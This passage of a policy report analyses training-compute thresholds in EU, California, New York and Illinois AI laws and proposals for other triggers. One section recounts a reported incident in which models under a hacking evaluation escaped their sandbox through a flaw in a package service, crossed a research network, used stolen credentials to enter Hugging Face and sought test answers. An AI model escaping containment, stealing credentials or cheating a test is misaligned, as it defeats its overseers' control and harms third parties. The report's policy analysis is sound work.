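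Corporate groups are another weak point. California adds up the revenue of affiliated companies when it decides whether a developer is large, but has no such rule for their compute. Two subsidiaries of one parent could therefore argue that neither had used 10²⁶ FLOP. That argument would be harder to make under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". But a company that simply downloads an unrelated company's model probably isn't acting in concert with it.

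The earlier Illinois bill refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". It doesn't specify how much of that compute the person must have used, so it may be easier to apply to the second company.

California could still settle the matter. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the state has to decide which companies SB 53 should apply to as it puts the law into practice. The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The statute only allows the department to send recommendations to the legislature, although Curl describes it as able to update the definition.

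### What developers must report

Of these jurisdictions, only the EU expressly requires a compute figure by law. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The provider must estimate the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explain how it reached the estimate. Developers allocate compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to make an estimate before the large pretraining run begins, which means notification can be due before the model exists.

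| Jurisdiction | What a developer reports | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Compute estimate and method | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of knowing it will | European Commission |
| California | Basic facts about a new frontier model | By the day of release | The public |
| California | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| California, large developers | Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
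| New York | Critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| New York, large developers | Statement of ownership and contacts | Before operating in the state, then every two years | The same office |
| Illinois | Critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours | State emergency management agency and attorney general |

The law firm Clark Hill is the source for the Illinois deadline. In California and New York, a developer must also warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. Illinois also requires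 independent safety audits.

California's public report must give a model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, but not its training compute. The state may therefore learn that a model is above 10²⁶ FLOP only if its developer says so. A developer that wrongly concludes it is below the threshold, perhaps by leaving out its discarded rollouts, would have no reason to send the state anything that revealed the mistake. New York's office can ask for additional information, which could include compute, in the ownership statement.

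The EU's notification doesn't solve the problem of unknown post-training shares either, because providers must report one total and don't have to divide it between pretraining and RL. They might give that division when explaining their method, but the public wouldn't necessarily see it.

The EU's duties took effect in August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

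### Estimating RL compute before training

Developers need to estimate RL compute in advance to know whether they will cross a threshold. The Commission accepts either the parameter method or the hardware method, as long as the provider judges its estimate to be accurate within 30%. A developer that applies the 6N rule, the guidelines' standard formula for language models, to RL should add the compute for generating rollouts and for running any reference model. The hardware method is easier to use in advance because it doesn't depend on how long the rollouts turn out to be.

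In the two-stage example, 100,000 Nvidia H800 chips running at 10% of their peak speed would need 35 days to do 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL. But Denain and Wu's range for RL is 5–20% of peak speed. Over the same 35 days, the chips would do 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 5% and 6 × 10²⁵ at 20%. With pretraining included, the model's total could be from 9.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would be within the EU's 30% margin at either extreme. California's and New York's definitions have no margin of error, and the model would be just below their threshold at one extreme and well above it at the other. These definitions also depend partly on what the developer "intends to use".

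A short trial run would narrow the range by measuring how fast the chips work during RL. The developer could then set a limit in FLOP instead of days and keep a running count of the compute used for generation and training. In this example, it would have to stop RL at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to avoid exceeding 10²⁶. An EU provider that expects to stay below 10²⁵ must keep a similar count even after release, because the Commission treats the provider's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a later round of RL will take the total over the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this.

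## Whether the thresholds have missed frontier models

The strongest evidence that a compute threshold has missed frontier models is a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he added that some had taken considerably less. The California law SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model only above 10²⁶ FLOP, so it doesn't apply to these models.

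backslashN reports that McCandlish confirmed on X that the figure includes RL. The confirmation is second-hand, but it matters because SB 53's total also includes RL, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out. If McCandlish had meant pretraining alone, some of the models could have been above the legal threshold after all.

### What Anthropic did and didn't disclose

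McCandlish didn't name the models, give a FLOP figure for any of them or divide the compute between pretraining and RL. Nesov guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, were below 10²⁶ FLOP, while Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 were above it. If so, SB 53 covers Anthropic's strongest models. It also covers Anthropic as a company, because training a single model above the threshold makes a developer a frontier developer. The law misses the individual models below the threshold, which Anthropic can release without the public report that SB 53 requires for each new frontier model, though it may publish the same information voluntarily.

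It is also unclear which compute Anthropic counted. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly by distillation from the larger Mythos 5. If it was, and Anthropic left out the compute used to train Mythos 5, the compute behind Opus 4.8 could be well above 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the compute used to train a teacher model counts.

Willison (2025) published a note in March 2025 saying that Anthropic didn't consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10²⁶ FLOP model and that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per H100 hour and 30% of the chip's peak speed, $30 million pays for about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic said then that future models would be much bigger, but most of its 2026 models still hadn't reached 10²⁶ FLOP.

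Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient because investors and customers value efficiency. But McCandlish expects a lower threshold, which the company supports, to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and says that publishing the information hurts the company competitively. That makes the statement more credible than an ordinary advertisement.

The same models probably exceed the EU's threshold, which is a tenth of California's. Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models is 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about seven times the EU's threshold and three quarters of California's.

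### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, outside regulation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had admitted that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

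KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the escape happened while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The models' only route out of the test environment was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in it, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The local news site Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents took part.

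The incident did go unreported under SB 53, but McCandlish's explanation differs from the state's. Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, referring to the seriousness of the incident. SB 53 requires reports on a short list of events, such as deaths and injuries, and according to KQED it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Neither the seriousness threshold nor that exclusion depends on training compute.

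For McCandlish's explanation to hold as well, the models involved would have to be below 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute they took, and McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic doesn't have other developers' training data. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, could well have been below the threshold, since Epoch AI's median estimate of GPT-5's training compute was only half that amount. Another was an unreleased model that OpenAI called even more capable. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which very probably took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If the unreleased model was an early version of Astra, at least one of the attacking models very probably exceeded the threshold.

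Either way, a lower compute threshold wouldn't have made the hack reportable, because it wouldn't have changed the law's list of incidents. California's advisers seem to agree, since the review announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends expanding incident reporting.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. That bill also had a 10²⁶ threshold, so his claim can be true only if at least one of the models was above it. The incident shows a gap in SB 53's reporting rules but is weak evidence about the compute threshold.

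### Two explanations of a miss

A capable model can fall below a threshold in two ways. Let C be all the compute used to train the model, c the part a regulator counts, and T the threshold.

- **Undercounting:** c is below T, but C is above it. The regulator leaves out RL, for example, or a teacher's training.
- **Efficiency:** C itself is below T, because the developer gets more capability from each FLOP than lawmakers expected.

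Undercounting can be fixed by counting more. Efficiency can't. Two invented models, tested against a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, make the difference clear.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| RL | 3 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| RL share | 27% | 44% |
| Result if only pretraining counts | Missed | Missed |
| Result if RL counts too | Covered | Missed |

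Model B has the higher RL share, yet it stays below the threshold even when its RL is counted. If McCandlish's figure includes RL, the same is true of the Claude models below the threshold, and a legal definition that counted RL still wouldn't cover them.

Post-training could still be the reason these models are so capable, since Epoch AI attributes a roughly tenfold gain to reasoning training. If so, the thresholds missed these models because RL made training more productive, even though the official total included all RL compute. People who say that post-training has broken compute thresholds often don't separate this explanation from the claim that RL compute goes uncounted.

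McCandlish of Anthropic attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms rather than to more compute alone, and Radar Digital reports that Kaplan, also of Anthropic, holds the same view. Neither distinguishes better pretraining from better RL. Both kinds of improvement have probably contributed, because Claude's scores rose at constant pretraining loss until early 2025 and that loss has since fallen.

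Improvements of this kind make any fixed compute threshold less effective. Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026 improve a model about as much as tripling its compute would. If so, a model as capable as Fable 5.0, which Nesov thinks took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take 10²⁶ with these methods, and one more small improvement would put it below California's threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold every year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023, when the US executive order introduced that figure, would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much.

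Lawmakers had worried more that the thresholds would cover too many models. Orrick explains that SB 53 requires an annual review of its definitions because growing investment could push more models over the threshold and bring in developers the law wasn't written for. A fixed threshold can cover an unremarkable model that a less efficient company trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and miss a better one trained with half the threshold amount.

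### DeepSeek and the EU's threshold

The EU's lower threshold had a similar problem almost two years earlier. DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6N rule, that took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

DeepSeek then used RL to turn the same base model into R1, which it released in January 2025. Khatri and colleagues put the RL for R1-Zero, the experimental version, at 3.75% of pretraining compute, which brings the total to about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek trained R1 in several further steps, but the total would have reached 10²⁵ FLOP only if the RL had used twice as much compute as pretraining, more than 50 times as much as for R1-Zero.

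R1 was close to the best model in the world. It scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's public index, compared with 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 and 137.2 for GPT-4.5, which came out a month after R1. Even Epoch AI's lower estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is about 19 times R1's total, so a regulator using compute alone would have examined GPT-4.5 but not R1.

A year later, DeepSeek-V3.2 was still below the threshold. Its original pretraining, its training on an additional 944 billion tokens, and post-training at 10% of pretraining compute come to about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if post-training had used as much compute as the original pretraining, the total would still have been below the threshold, at 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

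These totals leave out any use DeepSeek made of other companies' models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. If so, some of R1's ability came from compute that OpenAI had spent. The EU's guidelines would exclude that compute from R1's total because it went into training the teacher model. This would be a kind of undercounting, but not one caused by leaving out RL.

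V3 and R1 came out before the EU's duties took effect in August 2025, so DeepSeek didn't escape any duties at the time. The European Commission can also designate such a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. The case is therefore stronger evidence against the 10²⁵ threshold than against the AI Act as a whole.

Nobody can say what fraction of frontier models the thresholds miss. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, but many of its entries are estimates, and the count doesn't show how many capable models are below that line. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would at least give an official count for Europe, but SB 53 doesn't require a list. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying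 with SB 53".

### The argument over what thresholds are for

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at which scale. One example was Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by the 6N rule. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed it the following year with about a fifth as much compute. Newsom made a related argument in his message vetoing SB 1047, quoted by KQED, where he warned that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

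*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators built their rules around larger and larger pretraining runs just as companies were turning to reasoning and other methods. This is partly wrong about the law, because the EU and the states count more than pretraining compute. But counting all compute doesn't restore the old link between compute and capability, so the objection still applies to the threshold values.

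Defenders reply that a threshold was never meant to measure risk. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law and AI, treats it as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler do. On this view, the precautions required of developers above the threshold should depend on tests of the model's capabilities.

This answers several of the objections. A filter can be imprecise, because testing can clear a large model that is harmless. Hooker compares Falcon with Llama, which are models from different years, while a filter only needs to pick out the most capable models of its own time. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, compute tracked capability at the frontier well enough for that purpose, though their data end in March 2025.

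The reply is much weaker against misses. In a two-step process,

share of dangerous models caught = share above the threshold × share of those that the tests identify

If 60% of dangerous models are above the threshold and tests identify 90% of those, regulators catch 54% of all dangerous models. Perfect tests would raise that only to 60%, because models below the threshold aren't tested. Testing can correct for a threshold that captures too many models, but not for one that captures too few. The Anthropic disclosure therefore matters more than examples of large, harmless models. California's legislature knowingly accepted part of this risk, acknowledging in its findings that models "behind the frontier" may pose catastrophic risks in future (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). However, some of the models McCandlish described were at the frontier.

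How long a threshold misses a frontier model depends on who can correct it. The Commission can designate a model itself. According to a 2025 analysis by California State Assembly staff, an early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer. Lawmakers removed that power, and a later Assembly analysis describes the Department of Technology as offering guidance to the legislature instead. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* tells the department to take account of technological developments and the scientific literature, so the department has good reason to consider Anthropic's disclosure. But the legislature would still have to pass a bill to change the definition, and a frontier model can become obsolete in that time.

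The argument about small developers has also become somewhat weaker in California. Assembly staff said SB 53's revenue test, then $100 million and now $500 million, was added to protect smaller startups. That test already spares them the heaviest duties, whatever the compute threshold is. A compute threshold that misses Anthropic's models isn't sparing a small developer. The compute threshold does still spare smaller companies the lighter duties, such as publishing a report on each frontier model.

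The filter argument doesn't address the problem of secrecy. According to McCandlish, outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's compute, and Nesov was one of them. Anyone who relied on such estimates would have thought that SB 53 covered models it didn't. The public learned otherwise only because Anthropic chose to say so, in most cases after it had released the models.

Missing a frontier model would matter more under an international agreement to limit AI development than under a law that requires reports. The LessWrong user backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal that would publish algorithmic advances and rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less compute than expected, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another user, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that covert projects would be easier and that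 a pause couldn't last as long. Nesov is less pessimistic, because the most dangerous capabilities may still require more than 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish's statement can't settle whether they do, since it covers most of Anthropic's models but leaves out the compute used for the strongest.

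## Proposals to change what triggers the rules

If a compute threshold misses efficient models, lawmakers could lower it. Other proposals would set a separate threshold for post-training, include inference in the compute calculation, or stop using compute as the main trigger.

### Lowering the line to 10²⁵ FLOP

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals mainly for the US federal government. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic then circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. A spokesperson said the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic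 wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

The bill's compute threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's. The lower threshold would help the bill cover efficiently trained models. It would probably cover the Claude models that backslashN reports were below California's threshold even with their RL compute counted.

The lower threshold would go out of date in the same way as the old one. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a tenfold cut makes up for about two years of progress. Some strong models are already below the new threshold. DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold would have to be about a thirtieth of California's to cover it.

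David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in a post that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, he argued that the proposed 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models, and that large labs could absorb the cost of complying more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

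The hundredfold gap looks too large, at least for Anthropic. Most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold, and Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0 is 30 times the threshold.

Sacks's point about small companies is stronger. At $2 per H100 hour and 30% of the chip's peak speed, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $19 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Many of those will come from the same few companies, though, so the number of developers covered should be much smaller.

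Sacks's objection is strong against a law that has only a compute threshold, but weak against one that also has a test based on revenue and research spending, as Anthropic's framework does. Under that framework, a startup with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would be exempt however much compute it used. 24/7 Wall St.'s account of the draft bill mentions only the compute threshold.

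McCandlish answered for Anthropic in December that a lower threshold would affect the company more than most other developers. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that Anthropic is writing rules that only its rivals would have to follow, but it doesn't address fixed costs. If complying cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), a startup would pay about a quarter of the price of its 10²⁵ FLOP training run, while the expense would be very small for Anthropic.

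### The bill's other conditions

A lower threshold brings more models under the law, but the draft would do less about them than its critics want. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the labs and their models. A lab could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

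The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model.

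*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises several of these provisions. Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas Anthropic's own framework had suggested that governments explore licensing them, rate them, and randomly assign the best ones to labs. The judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

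The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. A single federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would replace three state thresholds of 10²⁶, so the rules would cover more models but fewer authorities could enforce them. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, although he prefers the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

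Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its draft bill that overrides state laws. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the harm figures came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also argued that the power to block a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that some AI accidents can't be undone, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

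### A separate limit for post-training

MIRI's proposed treaty is far stricter, because its purpose is to halt the development of superintelligence until developers can do it safely. Ruiloba Portilla lists its three limits:

- Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need a declaration, approval and oversight.
- Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.
- Post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP would be illegal.

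The first two limits don't work well for models that already exist. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the model. If a treaty counted only new compute against the 10²⁴ limit, a developer could legally train the model with about eight times as much RL compute as DeepSeek used to turn it into R1-Zero. If the treaty counted all the compute behind the model, the total would already be over the limit, and even trivial fine-tuning would be illegal. A separate limit for post-training avoids both results.

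Post-training should also have a lower limit than pretraining because a small amount of it can add a lot of capability. If reasoning training gives a tenfold gain, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer could comply with the treaty by using 9 × 10²³ FLOP for pretraining and 10²³ for RL, and still get a model that reasons like one pretrained far above the treaty's limit.

The RL runs that produced the first open reasoning models, described in earlier sections, used an amount of compute close to the 10²³ limit.

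| RL run | Estimated compute | Compared with the 10²³ limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | Slightly above |
| MiniMax-M1 | 4.6 × 10²² to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Could be on either side |
| DaisyRose-27B | 2.2 × 10²² FLOP | Well below |

Better methods could easily undermine a limit this close to existing practice. A developer that needed half as much RL compute as DeepSeek could legally train its own version of R1-Zero. It could also use distillation. If the chips ran at 25% of their peak speed, DeepSeek-V3's post-training, including distillation from R1, took about 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is too little even to require approval.

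The treaty would also have to define where pretraining ends, since a developer with compute to spare under the 10²⁴ limit would want to call its later stages pretraining. It would have to add up successive runs on the same model, or a developer could do ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each.

Enforcement would be expensive. At 10% of peak speed, 10²² FLOP of RL takes 100 H800 chips about 12 days and costs around $56,000, so inspectors would have to find projects that a small company could afford. RL is also easier to spread across many sites than pretraining, because the computers need to exchange model updates less often. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL on a global network that anyone could join. About four fifths of that project's compute went into inference.

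### One index for training and inference

A post-training limit does nothing about users who run a finished model for longer. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest putting both kinds of compute into one measure:

C_OOM = a × log(C_tr) + b × log(C_inf)

C_tr is training compute, C_inf is inference compute, and the weights a and b set how much each counts toward the index. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call the index "straightforward, albeit imperfect" and don't give values for the weights.

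Those values decide which models a regulator would cover. Ruiloba Portilla's benchmark data are useful for testing this because they include two groups of models that both scored 70% on GPQA Diamond but used different amounts of training and inference. Model A, from one group, used 10²⁵ FLOP of training and 111,300 tokens of inference. Model B, from the other, used 10²⁴ FLOP and 1.6 million tokens. If A has 100 billion active parameters and B has 32 billion, the 2N rule gives 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP of inference for A and 1.0 × 10¹⁷ for B. With base-10 logarithms, the index has the following values.

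| Weights | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0.7 | 36.4 | 35.9 | A |
| a = 1, b = 1.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 | About equal |
| a = 1, b = 2 | 57.7 | 58.0 | B |

The first row uses the weight from Ord's rule of thumb. With the weights in that row, a threshold of 36.2 would cover A and exempt B, although the two did equally well on the test. To treat them equally, b has to be about 1.5 times a. If the regulator counted inference in tokens instead of FLOP, b would have to be about 0.86 times a.

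Those ratios hold for only one benchmark. b should be close to zero for medical conversations like those in HealthBench and much higher for hacking challenges. A regulator could choose weights for the most dangerous use it wanted to prevent, but the index would then overstate the effect of extra inference on most other tasks.

The formula also lets training and inference compute replace each other without limit, so even a tiny model would eventually score as high as a frontier model if given enough inference. Ruiloba Portilla's data instead show roughly L-shaped curves, on which training and inference can replace each other only up to a point. A rule with a minimum for training compute would fit those curves better than a sum does.

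The index would also be difficult to apply, because inference compute depends on who is using the model, whereas training compute is a property of the model. A regulator would have to base the index on the largest inference budget a developer offers, and a downloadable model has no such maximum.

### Governing inference budgets directly

Another approach is to regulate the inference budget itself. *The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that current rules treat capability as fixed once training ends, using DeepSeek-R1 as its main example. The poster proposes three reforms, which regulators could add to the code of practice for the EU's AI Act.

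| Reform | What the developer would do | How a regulator would check |
|---|---|---|
| Inference budget declaration | Declare the largest reasoning budget available for one call to the model | Signed technical specifications and logs fit for an audit |
| Multi-budget evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget it offers | A benchmark matched to that budget |
| Reasoning trace logging | Keep the model's full reasoning in high-risk uses and show it to auditors on request | Disclosure of hidden reasoning, and of training that makes written reasoning less reliable |

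The second reform is the most useful because it addresses what *The Inference Gap* calls evaluation staleness, in which customers can give a model a larger compute budget than its testers did. AISI's results confirm this problem. The reform would, however, make testing longer and more expensive.

The declaration covers only a single call, which makes it less helpful. Caparelli Piochi points out that an AI agent may make hundreds of calls for one task. With a limit of 100,000 tokens per call, 500 calls could use 50 million tokens, so a developer could accurately declare a low limit and still offer a great deal of inference. A limit per task or per customer would be more informative, though customers could open several accounts.

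Reasoning logs would help investigators find out what a model did only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges in the poster that researchers can't yet ensure this. Caparelli Piochi also says that distillation needs to be addressed separately, by disclosing where a model's capabilities came from, and that downloadable models could carry only a written statement about inference budgets.

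These reforms don't provide a new trigger. If they applied only to models above 10²⁵ FLOP, R1 would still be exempt. Applying them to every general-purpose model would cover R1, but would also require testing by many developers whose models pose little danger.

### Triggers based on measured capability

The most direct trigger would be a model's capabilities. In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom asked whether rules should depend on a model's cost and computations or on its actual risks. In its framework, Anthropic starts with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but says a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls.

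A threshold just below R1's score on Epoch AI's public index would have covered R1 and o1 in early 2025 but not GPT-4.5, which took far more compute than R1. A general index is a poor measure of danger, and the gaps between these scores are small, but the example shows that a trigger based on test scores can select quite different models from one based on compute. Testing the finished model also captures the effects of RL, efficient methods and distillation without anyone counting the compute.

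Nobody knows a model's capability until it exists, but some duties need to apply earlier, such as protecting the weights from theft and preparing for tests that could go wrong, as OpenAI's hacking test did. A developer can forecast a base model's strength from its pretraining loss, as Kaplan notes, but that forecast leaves out the effect of RL, which may contribute most of the dangerous skill.

Requiring tests only for dangerous models is also circular, because somebody has to test a model first to find out whether the requirement applies. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published after Newsom's veto, defends compute thresholds as the best available way to reduce the burden of regulation. A developer can tell that it is far below a compute threshold without paying for any tests.

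Lawmakers could use a low compute threshold to decide which developers must run tests, and the test results to decide which of them have heavier duties. A testing threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered R1. The tests would need generous inference budgets and well-designed tasks, because weak tests could let a developer escape the heavier duties.

Anthropic's framework already uses relative capability for one duty. A covered developer would have to publish a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, when it released a model materially more capable in a dangerous area than its previous ones, or a comparable model with materially weaker safeguards. This avoids the circular problem because covered developers have to test their models anyway. However, the compute and money criteria still decide which developers are covered.

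A fixed capability threshold wouldn't go out of date the way a compute threshold does. As training gets cheaper, the capability threshold would cover more models and smaller companies. That is reasonable if the danger comes from the capability itself, but it would strengthen Sacks's objection.

### Triggers based on the company

Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes the main case for regulating companies instead of individual models. Rules would apply to a developer once its annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passed a set amount. These rules would focus on how the company works, and rules for particular models and uses would matter less.

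Basing the trigger on a company's research budget would avoid most of the problems with counting compute. The budget includes RL, synthetic data, teacher models and failed experiments, and its total doesn't depend on which stage the company assigns them to. It is also less sensitive to a single efficient run, because final training runs are a small part of it. A company would know before it began training that it was covered.

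Anthropic proposed a trigger of this kind in July 2025. It would have applied to companies with $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The 2026 framework raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and added the compute threshold.

A spending threshold could miss capable developers, because they can be fairly small. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than $220 million on R&D compute in a year, so even with salaries and other costs, both could well be under a $1 billion threshold. A small company that further trained another company's model would also escape the rule, even if its version was dangerous. The rule could also cover a large company whose AI is harmless, and regulators would find it hard to check the accounts of foreign developers.

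The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) told California's working group on frontier models that it preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer, because a threshold should be clear, measurable and related to the risk. LawAI also expects any threshold to become obsolete, and wants officials to be able to update definitions quickly and regularly.

A law with a compute test and a company test catches more dangerous models if it covers models that meet either test than if it requires both. If each test catches 80% of dangerous models and their misses are unrelated, a law that accepts either test would catch 96%, while one that requires both would catch 64%. Anthropic's framework requires both, which protects startups but exempts any model that meets only one. DeepSeek's R1 would have been exempt because it didn't meet the compute test, regardless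 of the company's size.

### Which gaps each proposal would close

| Proposal | Uncounted RL | Efficient training | Later modification | Heavy inference | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line at 10²⁵ FLOP | Partly, since pretraining alone would put more models over the line | For about two years, if needs fall threefold a year | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Separate post-training limit | Yes | No | Yes, if successive runs count together | No | No, because it takes too little compute |
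| Training and inference index | Only if its training figure includes RL | No | Only if it includes the first company's compute | Yes, with suitable weights | No |
| Reforms in *The Inference Gap* | No | No | No | Partly, and mainly for models that the developer hosts | No |
| Measured capability | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone tests the new version | Up to the budget used in tests | Yes |
| Company size or spending | Yes | Partly, since small developers escape | Only if the second company is large | Only for large developers' models | Only if the company training the student is large |

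## Proposals to report or limit compute by its use

A compute threshold applies to a single model, so somebody has to decide which compute belongs to which model. An alternative is to track how a whole company divides its compute between research, serving customers and other uses. Compute spent on RL, teacher models, discarded rollouts and failed experiments would then count as research, whichever model it contributed to.

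The people who developed this approach mostly want to "pace" AI development, or delay when AI reaches a given level of capability. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). But a regulator that only wanted to know how much compute goes into post-training could use the same records.

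### From logs to a published split

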